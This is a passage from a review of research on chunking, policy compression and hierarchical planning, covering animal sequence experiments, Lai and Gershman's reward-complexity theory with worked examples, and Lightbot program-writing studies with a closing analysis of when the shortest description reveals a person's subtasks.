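A compression account can explain why chunks grow with practice, since an animal that has stored a solution no longer has to work it out. Ramkumar and colleagues also suggest that stored partial solutions may reduce the computation needed for longer movements. It is harder to explain why the monkeys kept stopping, because the shortest record of tens of thousands of identical trials would define the full sequence once and refer back to it each time. The computation needed for planning could explain why the monkeys didn't combine the whole sequence into one chunk, but the procedure may have contributed too. The monkeys received food each time they returned to the center and saw the next target only then, so they had reasons to pause there however demanding the planning was.

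### Chunk size and sequence length

A similar problem arises in Tosatto and colleagues' experiment with baboons, in which seventeen animals each performed a sequence of four touches 2,000 times. Their average chunk grew from 2.1 touches to 3.1, still short of the full four. If every touch counts as one instruction, writing out the session takes 8,000 instructions. Naming two pairs of touches reduces this to 4,004, and naming all four as one unit reduces it to 2,004. A preference for short descriptions should therefore favor a single chunk of four.

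In sequences of five touches, the baboons' average chunk grew for roughly the first 1,300 trials and then leveled off at about 3.1 touches, even though 21 baboons completed 4,000 trials each. Tosatto and colleagues had predicted an average of 4.9 by the end. They conclude that the maximum size of a chunk is between three and four items. People may divide sequences only above a certain length. Tosatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people showed no sign of dividing sequences of two or four key presses but did divide a sequence of six.

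Sequence length also seemed to affect the size of the baboons' chunks. After 1,000 trials, the average chunk was about 2.4 or 2.5 touches in the four-touch sequence, 3.0 in the five-touch sequence and 3.4 in a nine-touch sequence from earlier work. Tosatto and colleagues suggest that a longer sequence forces more information into a few chunks, while a short one gives little reason to form a single large chunk. Compression could explain the pattern in this way, but part of it follows from arithmetic. One break divides four touches into chunks that average two and nine touches into chunks that average 4.5, so the average would rise with length even if the animals always made the same number of breaks.

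A compression theorist could argue that chunks are limited to three or four items because memory can't hold a larger unit ready for use. This would fit the baboons' behavior reasonably well. But the limit would then explain the size of the chunks, and compression would explain only how a person or animal uses the available space.

### Grouping without a repeated sequence

Farooqui and colleagues studied blocks of trials that people could not predict, unlike the learnable sequences in the experiments above. On each trial, people saw two numbers inside a colored border. They had to choose the smaller value if the border was blue and the number in the smaller font if it was green. The rule was equally likely to change or stay the same from one trial to the next. Each block had ten trials separated by short gaps, with a longer gap between blocks, and a number in the background counted down from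 ten.

Sixteen people treated the blocks as units, even though there was no sequence of actions to remember. They were slowest on the first trial of a block. Changing the rule normally slows people down, but it didn't on the first trial, as if starting a block had cleared the previous rule. Response times then rose gradually from the second trial to the tenth, while changing the rule slowed people less and the number of errors stayed about the same. Farooqui and colleagues conclude that people started new, smaller units at varying points within the block. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation, because tired people should also make more errors and have more trouble changing rules.

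To reveal the smaller units, Farooqui and colleagues asked 31 other people to count the trials in threes or in fives. Response times now peaked at the start of each group, and the gradual rise disappeared. Going back to one in the count might itself take time, so this doesn't prove that people prepare a new unit whenever they slow down. That explanation is harder to apply to another result. When 23 people performed blocks of eight trials, they took an estimated 61 to 200 milliseconds longer to start an easy block, in which the rule never changed, than a difficult one, in which it could change. The researchers argue that people could prepare an entire easy block at once, which took longer at the beginning. From the second trial onward, responses became faster in the easy blocks and slower in the difficult ones.

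Limited memory for sequences can't explain these groups, because there was no sequence to remember. The rules repeated even though the actions did not, so a block could still be compressed into a short description, such as "Follow the border color for ten trials." This description resembles a subtask more than a memorized chunk of key presses, since it has an end point and each action depends on what the person sees. But the same rules applied throughout the session in the first experiment, so splitting a block into groups of varying size would make its description longer. The most natural explanation is that people can prepare and sustain control over only a limited stretch of demanding work at a time.

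## Choices made under limited capacity

People who perform a sequence from memory know roughly what comes next, but in many everyday choices they have to look at the situation to find out what to do. For example, in an experiment where each picture has its own correct key, a person needs some information about the picture on every trial. The theory of policy compression makes exact predictions about people's mistakes when they can't use all of that information.

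### Reward and policy complexity

Lai and Gershman calculate policy complexity as

*I*(*S*; *A*) = Σ *P*(*s*) Σ *π*(*a*|*s*) log₂ [*π*(*a*|*s*) / *P*(*a*)]

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. *P*(*s*) is how often state *s* occurs, *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in that state, and *P*(*a*) is the overall frequency of the action across all states. The ratio in brackets compares how likely an action is in this state with how likely it is in general. For someone who behaves the same way everywhere, every ratio is one and the complexity is zero. For someone with four equally common states and a different action for each, the ratio is always four, so the complexity is two bits.

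The person in this theory maximizes average reward while keeping policy complexity at or below a capacity *C*. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for action *a* in state *s*, the best policy is

*π*(*a*|*s*) ∝ *P*(*a*) × e^(*βQ*(*s*, *a*))

The exponential term gives more weight to actions that bring high reward in the current state, while *P*(*a*) gives more weight to actions that the person takes often, whatever the state. The number *β*, which is unrelated to the *β* in the memory-error model, sets the balance between the two. A person with little capacity has a low *β* and relies on frequent actions. With enough capacity, *β* is so high that *P*(*a*) has little effect.

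The reward-complexity curve shows the highest reward possible at each level of complexity. It usually rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the first few bits encode the distinctions that increase reward most. Its slope is 1/*β* if information is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Nobody can be above the curve, and anyone below it could get more reward with the same amount of information.

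*An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) gives several reasons to treat policy complexity as a burden. It measures how many bits a person must store to remember the policy, and it reflects how long it takes to find a suitable action by drawing candidates at random and rejecting the bad ones. In a simple case it also yields Hick's law, under which response time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Lai and Gershman suppose that people decode an action from a compressed code at a constant number of bits per second. Time pressure should then lower policy complexity, because people have time to decode fewer bits.

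### A case with three pictures

Suppose a person sees three pictures equally often and can choose between two actions. Action 1 is right for two of the pictures and action 2 is right for the third. A right choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and *β* is 2.

The formula depends on *P*(*a*), which itself depends on the policy, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves it in repeated rounds. The first round assumes that both actions are equally frequent, which gives the right action a weight of e², or 7.39, against 1 for the wrong one. The person then chooses correctly 88 percent of the time, and action 1 makes up 62.7 percent of all choices. Putting this frequency back into the formula raises it to 67.9 percent, and after further rounds it settles at 71.9 percent.

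For the two pictures that share action 1, the final weights are 0.719 × 7.39 = 5.31 for the right action and 0.281 for the wrong one, so the person errs 5 percent of the time. For the odd picture, the weights are 0.281 × 7.39 = 2.08 for the right action and 0.719 for the wrong one, so the person errs 26 percent of the time. The policy uses 0.26 bits when either of the first two pictures appears and 0.66 bits when the odd one does, for an average of 0.39 bits. A policy that never errs uses 0.92 bits on average.

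A plain softmax rule, the usual choice rule in reinforcement learning, leaves out *P*(*a*). It predicts a 12 percent error rate for each of the three pictures. The average under policy compression is also 12 percent, so the two rules earn the same reward, but policy compression uses 0.39 bits instead of 0.43, only 8 percent less. Because the total number of errors is the same, a psychologist has to compare error rates across pictures to tell the rules apart. An observer might also mistake the frequent wrong answers to the odd picture for a preference for action 1.

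| *β* | Frequency of action 1 | Policy complexity (bits) | Average reward | Errors, two shared pictures | Errors, odd picture | Errors under plain softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 or less | 100% | 0 | 0.67 | 0% | 100% | 33% or more |
| 1 | 86% | 0.08 | 0.73 | 6% | 69% | 27% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.88 | 5% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.64 | 0.95 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Very high | 67% | 0.92 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

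At the lowest capacities, the person ignores the pictures and always takes action 1, which is right two-thirds of the time. Almost all additional capacity goes toward recognizing the one picture that requires a different action. The error rate on the other two pictures stays below 7 percent at every *β*.

### Three tasks with pictures and keys

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. There were three tasks, each comparing two conditions. In the first, either the pictures were equally common or one appeared three times as often as each of the others. In the second, each picture had its own correct key in one condition. In the other, a single key was correct for all three pictures, although two of them also had a second key that was just as good. In the third, two pictures always shared a best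 key, as in the worked case, and the time limit was either two seconds or one.

The table gives the change between conditions as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people. If the differences were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.25 would mean that about 60 percent of people changed in the same direction as the average.

| Measure | One common picture | One key correct for all | Shorter time limit |
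|---|---|---|---|
| Policy complexity | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Average reward | +0.34 | +0.89 | −0.49 |
| Response time | −0.36 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Bias toward the frequent key | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.31 and 0.34 | +0.32 |

In the first two tasks, the bias is a preference for the frequent key over another key with an equal reward, shown separately for two pictures. In the third task, it is the increase in how often people wrongly pressed the frequent key for the odd picture. The time limit did not significantly change how often people chose the second-best key for the other two pictures. If hurrying had simply made people careless, these errors should have risen as well.

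The biases are all in the predicted direction but modest. The higher reward in the first task is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people had three times as much practice with the common picture, and that alone could have raised their average.

In the second task, a person could earn every available reward by always pressing the shared key, a policy with a complexity of zero bits. Yet complexity was similar in the two conditions and rose slightly as people learned. If using information always carried a penalty, complexity should have fallen toward zero. A fixed cap on complexity would explain the result more easily, since a person below the cap has no reason to simplify further. Lai and Gershman's preferred model has both a cap and a level of reward that the person aims for. They also note that in games without an explicit reward, people sometimes seem to prefer complex policies,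 perhaps because these give them more control.

The rival models were standard reinforcement learning and a version with limited working memory added. Neither has a mechanism for favoring an action because it is common across pictures. Both also predicted that people with more complex policies would respond faster. In fact, these people responded more slowly in every condition, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The compression models fit the data better overall, but the better fit may not come entirely from compression, because Lai and Gershman fitted choices and response times together and used different response-time formulas for the two kinds of model.

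None of the rival accounts included a habit of repeating frequent key presses. Such a habit would produce the same bias, and it might also grow when people have to hurry. Policy compression could explain why people have this habit, but these tasks don't show that it does. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that motor habits and other kinds of repetition may have contributed, and that most people fell short of the reward-complexity curve.

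Remembering more pictures should also increase the bias, because the same capacity must cover more of them. In earlier data from 40 people, Lai and Gershman found that the bias increased slightly with the number of pictures, but not steadily. In a related explanation, *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (2024) proposes that people respond more slowly when they have more pictures to tell apart because larger sets require higher policy complexity. In its two experiments, people adjusted their policy complexity to the cost of time.

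Individuals' policy complexity was fairly consistent across tasks, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57 between one task and another. This could reflect a stable capacity or just how hard each person was willing to work.

### When there are many possible actions

People can easily keep every option in mind when there are only three keys, but a cook deciding what to make for dinner can't consider every dish. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) add this limit to the theory by assuming that people consider only some of the actions and find the best policy using only those.

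Their experiment had six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had its own number key, which earned 1 point, while the other number keys lost 0.18. A seventh, "safe" key earned 0.2 for any picture, and missing the deadline lost 1 point. People could earn 0.2 per trial without looking at the pictures, or 1 per trial with a policy of about 2.58 bits.

Ignoring some keys simplifies this task but loses many points. Someone who considers only the safe key and three of the number keys can at best earn 1 point for three pictures and 0.2 for the others, an average of 0.6, with a policy complexity of 1.79 bits. Someone who spread the same 1.79 bits over all six number keys could earn about 0.86, despite pressing the wrong key about 12 percent of the time, but would have to keep track of twice as many number keys. The loss from ignoring keys is smaller at low complexity, where the safe key accounts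 for most choices.

Liu and Gershman analyzed 75 of the 101 people they recruited, excluding those who missed the deadline on 20 or more trials. Each person completed 96 trials at each of three deadlines (half a second, one second and two seconds). With more time, people used more of the keys and chose the safe key less often, and their policies were more complex and earned more reward. Response times rose by about 0.27 seconds for each additional bit of policy complexity. The number of keys people used added little to the prediction of response times, and its effect was no longer significant when Liu and Gershman changed the rule for counting a key as used.

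The number of keys people used had a correlation of 0.67 with complexity. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a person who uses *N* keys can't have a complexity above log₂ *N* bits. Liu and Gershman argue that this ceiling explains only part of the correlation, because people who used more keys also tended to be closer to their ceiling. If people had chosen their complexity at random, it would have been spread evenly below the ceiling.

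Thirteen of the 75 people don't fit the theory. They used six or seven keys but earned 0.15 or less per trial. Their policies had low complexity, but they would have earned more by pressing the safe key every time. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people misjudged what each key was worth, and simulations with noisy values produced similar results. The researchers had shown everyone the correct keys before the test, so forgetting may be part of the reason. The main results held without these 13 people, but low policy complexity can evidently come from confusion as well as from efficient compression.

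Liu and Gershman also simulated a task with 16 states and 32 actions to study which actions are worth considering. When the simulated agent had low capacity and could consider only a few actions, drawing them in proportion to their average value across all states worked better than drawing them with equal probability. This could explain an earlier finding that people who have to answer quickly give more similar answers to different questions. They may be falling back on options that are good in general.

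### Choices that lead to other choices

In all these experiments, the next picture doesn't depend on the key that the person presses. Actions in a longer task also change the situation. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend policy compression to such tasks with a simulated learner. After each move, the learner subtracts an information cost from the reward *r*:

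*r*′ = *r* − *w* [log *π*(*a*|*s*) − log *P*(*a*)]

The weight *w* sets the size of the penalty on information, so a high *w* corresponds to a low *β* in Lai and Gershman's formula. The learner estimates *P*(*a*) from a running average of its own moves and learns the value of each move in each place.

Wu and Sims simulated this on two small grids. On one, the learner had to reach a goal without falling into holes, and on the other it had to walk past a cliff. As *w* rose, policies became simpler and earned less reward. They predict response times from the information used in each place. The predicted responses are slow beside the holes and along the cliff, where a wrong move can lose a lot of reward, and fast in most other places. People might well slow down near the holes and cliff too, but the simulation can't test this, because the formula makes response time rise with complexity by definition.

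Wu and Sims changed the map after every 100 attempts, for a total of 20 maps. Learners with a high penalty on information, which favors simple policies, lost less at each change than learners with a low penalty, but they never scored as high. A person who expects the details of a task to change might therefore have a reason to ignore some of them, even with capacity to spare.

This measure of complexity does not depend on the order of the moves. A walker might take ten steps east and then ten north, or alternate between east and north for 20 steps. Each direction makes up half of the moves on both routes, so if the walker makes no mistakes, both policies have a complexity of one bit per step. Yet on either route, the walker could predict nearly every step from the one before. The theory has to count this kind of regularity to explain chunks.

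### Chunks that make looking unnecessary

*Policy compression* (Lai, 2024) describes "conditional policy compression", in which people use less information about the state by relying on something else they already know, such as their previous action in a sequence.

The mixture of AB, C and D from Wu, Éltető and colleagues' key-pressing experiment shows how much this can reduce the information needed per press. The cues A, B, C and D are equally common, so someone who looks at each cue and always presses the right key needs two bits per press. But B always follows A, so someone who treats AB as one unit has to look only when a unit begins, to find out which of the three it is. This takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and each unit contains 1.33 presses on average. They therefore need only 1.19 bits per press, about 40 percent less, and still make no errors. Simply favoring frequent keys could not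 reduce the information needed here, because all four are equally frequent.

Lai reports that experiments confirmed the prediction, and that people used chunks to reduce cognitive load when the order of events was predictable. *Chunking as Policy Compression*, the analysis code for a project on this idea, covers one experiment that varied the number of states and another that varied memory load and incentives. It examines accuracy, policy complexity and response times inside chunks, and compares models with and without chunks, and with and without an information cost. The comparison of models with and without an information cost matters because people could form chunks for other reasons. Wu, Éltető and colleagues, for example, explain chunks as a way to respond faster. Both explanations fit fast responses inside a chunk and the finding that people form chunks when cues are predictable. Evidence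 for the information cost would have to show that people chunk more when they have more to remember, even if speed is no more valuable than before.

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) describes artificial agents that prefer actions they could have predicted from their previous ones. The average gap between the policy and this prediction is an upper bound on policy complexity, so making actions more predictable also limits how much those actions can depend on the state. Across eight tasks, these agents earned more reward per bit than agents without the preference. This shows that the strategy can be efficient, but it doesn't show that people use it.

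Someone who relies on the chunk AB will tend to press B even if C appears after A, as in Wu, Éltető and colleagues' model. *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum* (Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues, 2026) reports such slips in a simulated brain circuit. The simulation is based on the anatomy of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from a much larger number of cells in the cortex. It has one network for the cortex and one for the striatum, and the cortical network can influence the striatal one only through a narrow, noisy channel.

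After reinforcement learning, the striatal network generated stable patterns of activity that tracked time, while the cortical network sent it simple control signals. The model produced chunks and the slips that come with them. Disturbing the cortical signals changed the model's behavior, but striatal activity still unfolded in sequence. An earlier version of the work, *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding*, suggests that the network learns chunks on top of these stable patterns when events are predictable.

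The model suggests how chunks could arise without the brain calculating mutual information. A narrow channel limits how much information the striatum receives about the current situation, so it has to continue a sequence partly without it. But the simulated circuit shows only that such a bottleneck can produce chunks. Based on lesion studies, Lai instead proposes that one part of the striatum learns a default policy from past actions, while a neighboring part learns what earns the most reward. The default keeps the second part's policies simple.

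### Low complexity without subtasks

Low policy complexity alone does not imply that a person has subtasks. The person in the three-picture case has a simple policy but nothing to divide, since each choice is a complete task. Liu and Gershman say their experiment contained no regularities that would encourage hierarchical thinking, yet people lowered the complexity of their policies when the deadline was short.

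Someone can also adopt subtasks without lowering policy complexity. In the earlier row of ten places, cutting the row in the middle shortens the code for the full set of trips. But a person going from the second place to the ninth makes the same seven moves whether or not they think of the first few as "leave the left half". If they always take the shortest path, their moves depend on their position and destination in the same way with or without the subtask, so their policy complexity is the same.

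Conditional policy compression could in principle explain why such a subtask is useful. Once a person has decided to leave the left half, the next move is always to the right, so they don't need to check where they are until they get out. But this reduction in information appears only if the calculation includes the subtask, which a record of states and moves leaves out. The row is also an unusually easy case, because its subtask is a single repeated move. In a town with several turns on the way to the exit, a person following a subtask would still have to use information about their location at each step, unless they had memorized the turns as a chunk.

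## Plans that people write out as programs

The experiments described so far relied on indirect signs of people's subtasks, but in the Lightbot game, people write their subtasks down. Players drag instructions into a list to make a robot on a grid of blocks switch on every light. They can also put a sequence of instructions in a separate box, called a subroutine, and run them all with a single instruction. The boxes show where each subtask begins and ends, so researchers can see the hierarchy directly.

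### Short programs and long routes

*Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) includes a puzzle in which players write a program to move a robot. The shortest route takes 46 actions, and subroutines can reduce its program to 29 instructions. Another route takes 87 actions but is so repetitive that 22 instructions are enough. Players who want the robot to take fewer actions should therefore write a different program from players who want a short program.

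The researchers gave six puzzles to 164 people with no programming experience. Some could use subroutines and others could not. Within each condition, one group earned more for shorter solutions and the other earned a fixed amount per solved puzzle. More than half of the solutions from people without subroutines used the fewest possible actions, even in the group with fixed pay. People with subroutines wrote shorter programs, but their robots took more steps. This happened even in the group with fixed pay, whose screens did not show the length of the program.

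People may have preferred short programs just because they had fewer instructions to drag into place. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that repetitive routes are also easier to keep in mind while planning. Their evidence comes from people without subroutines, who couldn't use repetition to shorten their programs. On two of the three puzzles designed for this comparison, those with fixed pay chose more compressible routes than those paid for short routes. But the shortest routes on these puzzles were designed to be hard to compress, so people who searched less carefully for a short route might have ended up with a more repetitive one anyway.

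### Predicting which program people write

Correa and colleagues used ten new puzzles to test more precise theories. They analyzed data from 171 people, none of whom had taken more than three college programming courses. Each person could use up to four subroutines per puzzle and had to start each puzzle afresh. The shortest program for a puzzle earned 40 cents and longer ones earned proportionally less, so people had a direct reason to minimize description length.

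The researchers compared three main theories, each of which gives every program a prior probability and then rules out programs that fail to solve the puzzle. Under the "step cost" theory, the prior probability falls exponentially with the number of actions the robot takes. Under the MDL theory, it falls exponentially with the number of instructions in the program, counting each subroutine's contents once.

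The third theory is a grammar that builds a program one instruction at a time. With probability *p*, the next instruction is a call to a subroutine. Otherwise it is one of the five actions, all equally likely. If the program already contains *n* calls, and *n*ₖ of them are to subroutine *k*, then

*P*(call *k* again) = *n*ₖ / (*n* + *α*)

*P*(create a new subroutine) = *α* / (*n* + *α*)

Each use of a subroutine therefore makes the next use more likely. In the theory, this represents a reuse preference, a tendency to reuse subroutines more than the savings in length alone would explain. The higher *α* is, the more likely a call is to go to a new subroutine instead of an old one. With *α* = 1, the second call has a 1/2 chance of going to the existing subroutine. If it does, the third call has a 2/3 chance of going there too.

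To compare the theories, Correa and colleagues generated many possible programs for each puzzle by finding at least 1,000 of the shortest routes and rewriting each one with every useful combination of subroutines. The table shows the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how poorly a model predicts people's programs and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, so a lower score is better. The main analysis used programs that the researchers had cleaned up, and the last column shows the results without this step.

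| Model | BIC, cleaned programs | BIC, programs as written |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 | 43,421 |
| Shortest program (MDL) | 33,582 | 36,869 |
| Fewest steps | 31,769 | 33,337 |
| MDL and steps | 30,549 | 33,043 |
| Grammar | 26,987 | 31,436 |
| Grammar and steps | 25,680 | 29,840 |

Combining MDL with steps improved on either alone, so people seem to care about both. The grammar did much better still. Its two extra parameters relative to MDL add only about 15 points to its score, while the improvement is several thousand. One of the two grammar models also gave the best predictions for every individual puzzle.

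The number of steps predicted people's programs better than program length did, which is surprising because people earned more money only for shorter programs. They may have found a short route first and compressed it afterward. In one puzzle, using a subroutine a fourth time to reach the last light would have made the program shorter but the route longer. Nobody wrote that program, and people who had used the subroutine three times wrote out a more direct route to the last light instead. Both MDL and the grammar favor the fourth use, so neither can explain this choice without a penalty for steps.

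### Different programs for the same actions

Correa and colleagues illustrate the preference for reuse with programs from three puzzles. The last column of the table gives each program's size in the simple code used earlier for the 18-step Lightbot route.

| Puzzle | Program | People who wrote it | Steps | Instructions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One subroutine, called three times | 59 | 18 | 13 | 42.1 |
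| A | One subroutine, called twice | 1 | 15 | 13 | 42.1 |
| B | One subroutine, called three times | 50 | 22 | 15 | 47.7 |
| B | Two subroutines | 3 | 22 | 15 | 54.0 |
| B | One longer subroutine, called twice | 3 | 22 | 18 | 56.1 |
| C | One subroutine, called more often | 19 | 20 | 16 | 50.5 |
| C | Two subroutines, each called less often | 3 | 20 | 15 | 54.0 |

In puzzle B, all three programs make the robot perform the same actions. The common program calls its subroutine three times, twice just after a left turn. Three people wrote a program that combines the left turn and the call in a second subroutine. Defining this second subroutine takes two instructions and saves two in the main list, so both programs have 15 instructions. An observer who knew every action and the length of the program still could not tell which of the two the person had written.

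In puzzle C, 19 people wrote the program with 16 instructions and only three wrote the one with 15, though both produce the same 20 actions. Predicting that people write the shortest program would therefore be less accurate than guessing between the two. The difference in length can be larger on longer routes. *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a person wrote 33 instructions and a computer found a program of 26 for the same actions, with the same number of subroutines.

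These examples are evidence against a theory in which people minimize the number of instructions, but they are weaker evidence against compression in general. The common programs in puzzles B and C are the shortest of those shown when measured in bits. A second subroutine adds bits because it needs another end mark and another name, and the extra name makes every symbol slightly longer. The grammar also defines a code, in which more probable programs have shorter descriptions. Correa and colleagues compared this code with a count in which every instruction has the same length, regardless of the number of subroutines. They did not test whether an MDL model that measured programs in bits would predict people's choices as well as the grammar.

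Puzzle A provides better evidence of a reuse preference because the two programs are equally long in both bits and instructions, and the popular one makes the robot take three more steps. The grammar explains the choice with the values that Correa and colleagues use for illustration (*p* = 1/2 and *α* = 1). The popular program has a third call where the other has an additional action. The third call has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while any particular action has a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, so the popular program is about 3.3 times as probable.

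However, this prediction reverses with the values that best fit the full set of programs, which are *p* = 0.12 and *α* = 4.23 for the grammar without step costs. The third call then has a probability of about 0.04 and the action about 0.18, so the formula gives a higher probability to the program that only one person wrote. Adding step costs increases that program's advantage. Some of the grammar's success on the full set may therefore come from favoring programs with few calls and few subroutines, rather than from favoring programs that reuse the same subroutine. People may have written the popular program in puzzle A because its subroutine matches a pattern that repeats visibly on the board.

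Knowing the most common program would also be of limited use to an observer. Depending on the puzzle, 5 to 35 percent of people wrote the most common program, and there were 32 to 125 different programs. Some of this variety arose because people chose different routes, which an observer could see, but people also differed in how they used subroutines. Those who wrote shorter programs tended to use more and longer subroutines (program length had a correlation of −0.79 with the number of subroutines and −0.83 with their length).

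### What the researchers cleaned away

Before the main analysis, Correa and colleagues changed 868 of the 1,668 programs (52 percent) so that more would match the ones they had generated. The share that matched rose from 41 to 78 percent. Some changes were harmless, such as putting subroutines in a standard order, but others could have made people seem more inclined to reuse subroutines than they were. In 13 percent of the programs, the researchers inserted calls wherever an existing subroutine would fit. In 28 percent, they replaced calls to subroutines that were used only once with the subroutines' contents.

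A subroutine that is called only once makes a program one instruction longer, so people who wrote one gave up part of their bonus. They may have planned to reuse it and then changed their minds, wanted to keep the main list tidy, or seen the subroutine as a meaningful part of the task, such as "get to the second staircase". The human program in Ho and colleagues' example contains such a subroutine, which moves the robot to a second set of stairs and across it. These subroutines are the strongest sign in the data that people sometimes form units for reasons other than making the program shorter, but the main analysis leaves them out.

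When Correa and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original, uncleaned programs, the grammar still did best, as the earlier table shows, but the best value of *α* rose from 4.23 to 68. At 4.23, the second call in a program has a 19 percent chance of going to the subroutine that already exists. At 68, the chance is 1.4 percent, so under the model nearly every early call should create a new subroutine. Cleaning the programs therefore doesn't change the general ranking of the theories, but it strongly affects the estimated preference for reuse.

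### Why people might reuse a subroutine

Correa and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might prefer to reuse subroutines. One is that many tasks contain repeated parts, so a subroutine that was useful once is likely to be useful again. Another is that reuse simplifies the search for a plan. A subroutine lets a person think several steps ahead at once, but each additional one adds an option to consider at every point. Focusing on a subroutine that has already worked leaves fewer options to consider seriously.

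People seemed to find the common programs easier. They wrote them faster and tested them less often, even after the researchers accounted for program length and the number of steps. This fits the idea that people choose subtasks that reduce the effort of planning. It could also mean that people who understand a puzzle quickly tend to arrive at the same obvious solution.

A third possibility makes the reuse preference part of compression. Dasgupta and Griffiths (2022), in *Clustering and the efficient use of cognitive resources*, ask how someone with limited memory should sort objects into groups. They measure the cost of a grouping by its entropy,

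*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the share of objects in group *c*. This is the average number of bits needed to say which group an object belongs to. It is zero if all the objects are in one group and highest if they are spread evenly. If the person's average capacity is fixed, the least restrictive assumption is that a grouping's probability is proportional to e^(−*kH*), where *k* is a positive constant. Adding an object to a large group costs less than adding it to a small one, so large groups tend to grow. Dasgupta and Griffiths show that for a reasonably large number of objects, this gives approximately the same rule as the grammar uses for subroutine calls.

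In a program, the objects are calls and the groups are subroutines. If four calls all go to one subroutine, no extra bits are needed to specify which subroutine each call uses, but if two go to one subroutine and two to another, each call needs one extra bit. On this account, a person who reuses a subroutine shortens a part of the description that the instruction count does not include. The programs in the three puzzles contain only a few calls, though, so the mathematical result may not apply closely to them. Nobody has tested this explanation against the others.

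### Units that people keep for later puzzles

Lightbot players lost their subroutines after each puzzle, so these experiments can't show whether people form units for future use. In the pattern-building task described at the beginning, people could save intermediate results as "helpers" and keep them for later patterns. In *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people 14 patterns of increasing difficulty. Of the 30 participants, 28 saved at least one helper, and the group saved 470 in total. The share of steps that used a helper rose from 21 percent on the first pattern to 87 percent on the last.

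Zhao and colleagues also compared people with a program that tries every possible solution, from shortest to longest, and adds each completed pattern to its building blocks. The more solutions the program had to try for a pattern, the longer people took (a correlation of 0.82 across patterns) and the more steps they used (0.79). The length of the shortest solution did not reliably predict either, although people failed more often on patterns with longer solutions. This suggests that effort depends more on the computation needed to find a plan than on the space needed to store it. But the study used only 14 patterns, and everyone saw them in the same order, so practice could have affected the correlations.

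The evidence that people choose helpers with future patterns in mind comes from Hernandez Cano and colleagues. Their first experiment probably had the same participants as Zhao and colleagues' study, since the number of people, their average age and their success rate all match. In the second experiment, with 30 other people, the helpers that people saved most often compressed the full set of patterns better than those chosen by an algorithm that looked only at past patterns.

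This comparison pools the choices of all 30 people, which removes individual mistakes and idiosyncrasies, so the most popular helpers could be better than a typical participant's. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also did not build a model that predicts future patterns from past ones, so their results don't show how people anticipate what will be useful.

### Written programs and plans in the head

The program someone submits may not match how they thought about the puzzle. Correa and colleagues point out that the game may encourage people to use more hierarchy than they would elsewhere. The screen provides empty boxes for subroutines, and the tutorial shows how to use them. People might reuse a subroutine because they think the researchers want them to. The payment for short programs is less of a concern for the reuse preference, since it should push people toward MDL. But the payment makes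 the experiment a poor test of whether people would compress their plans without being paid to.

A Lightbot subroutine is also simpler than most everyday subtasks. It runs the same instructions in the same order whatever the robot encounters, so it is closer to a memorized chunk than to a subtask with its own policy. Players also imagine the actions or watch the robot perform them, rather than carrying them out themselves, and can run the program as often as they like before it succeeds. Players who tested their programs more tended to use more subroutines, though the correlation was only 0.21.

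The finished program also doesn't show when the person thought of the subroutines. Some people may have planned with them from the beginning, while others may have worked out the whole route action by action and then looked for repeated runs to earn a larger bonus. Both could submit the same program, but only the first group would have had those subtasks in mind while solving the puzzle. A timed record of edits might distinguish them, because someone who compresses afterward should first write a long list of actions and then replace parts of it with calls.

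## When the shortest description would reveal a person's subtasks

Suppose an observer watches a Lightbot robot but can't see the player's program. The observer could find the shortest program that produces the same actions and conclude that its subroutines are the subtasks the player had in mind. This inference is valid under certain premises, but each of them can be false.

### The argument and its premises

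The argument has four premises:

1. The demonstrator uses the decomposition that is shortest in some code.
2. The observer measures length in the same code.
3. The observer has seen enough behavior to rank the decompositions by length.
4. Only one decomposition has the shortest length.

If all four are true, the observer must find the right subtasks. The demonstrator's decomposition and the one the observer picks are both the shortest, because the demonstrator and the observer rank the possibilities in the same order. Only one decomposition has that length, so the two must be identical.

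Even a slight approximation can leave the observer unsure of a person's subtasks. If people settle for a decomposition within a few bits of the shortest, the observer can be sure which one they use only when every alternative exceeds the shortest by more than that margin. In the row of ten places, cutting after the fourth place instead of the fifth adds less than three bits to a total of about 304.

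The observer may also be relying more on the theory than on the behavior. Each trip along the row has only one shortest path, so people who take shortest paths make the same moves wherever they divide the row. Watching more trips therefore can't show that a person divides it in the middle. The observer can only conclude this by assuming that the person uses the shortest decomposition, which seems to be false in some cases. On the subway ring, for example, people's choices suggested clusters that would make the code longer.

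### Ties, tasks and codes

Two decompositions can have equally short descriptions. In a row of eleven places, the best single cut under Solway and colleagues' code is just before or just after the sixth, which is the middle place. Either cut takes about 395 bits, compared with 420 for the undivided row. For someone coming from the left, the first cut implies the subtask "go to the sixth place" and the second implies "go to the seventh". Solway and colleagues note the same kind of tie in their town of 19 locations, where the single bottleneck can belong to either half. In such cases, an observer can at best report both possibilities.

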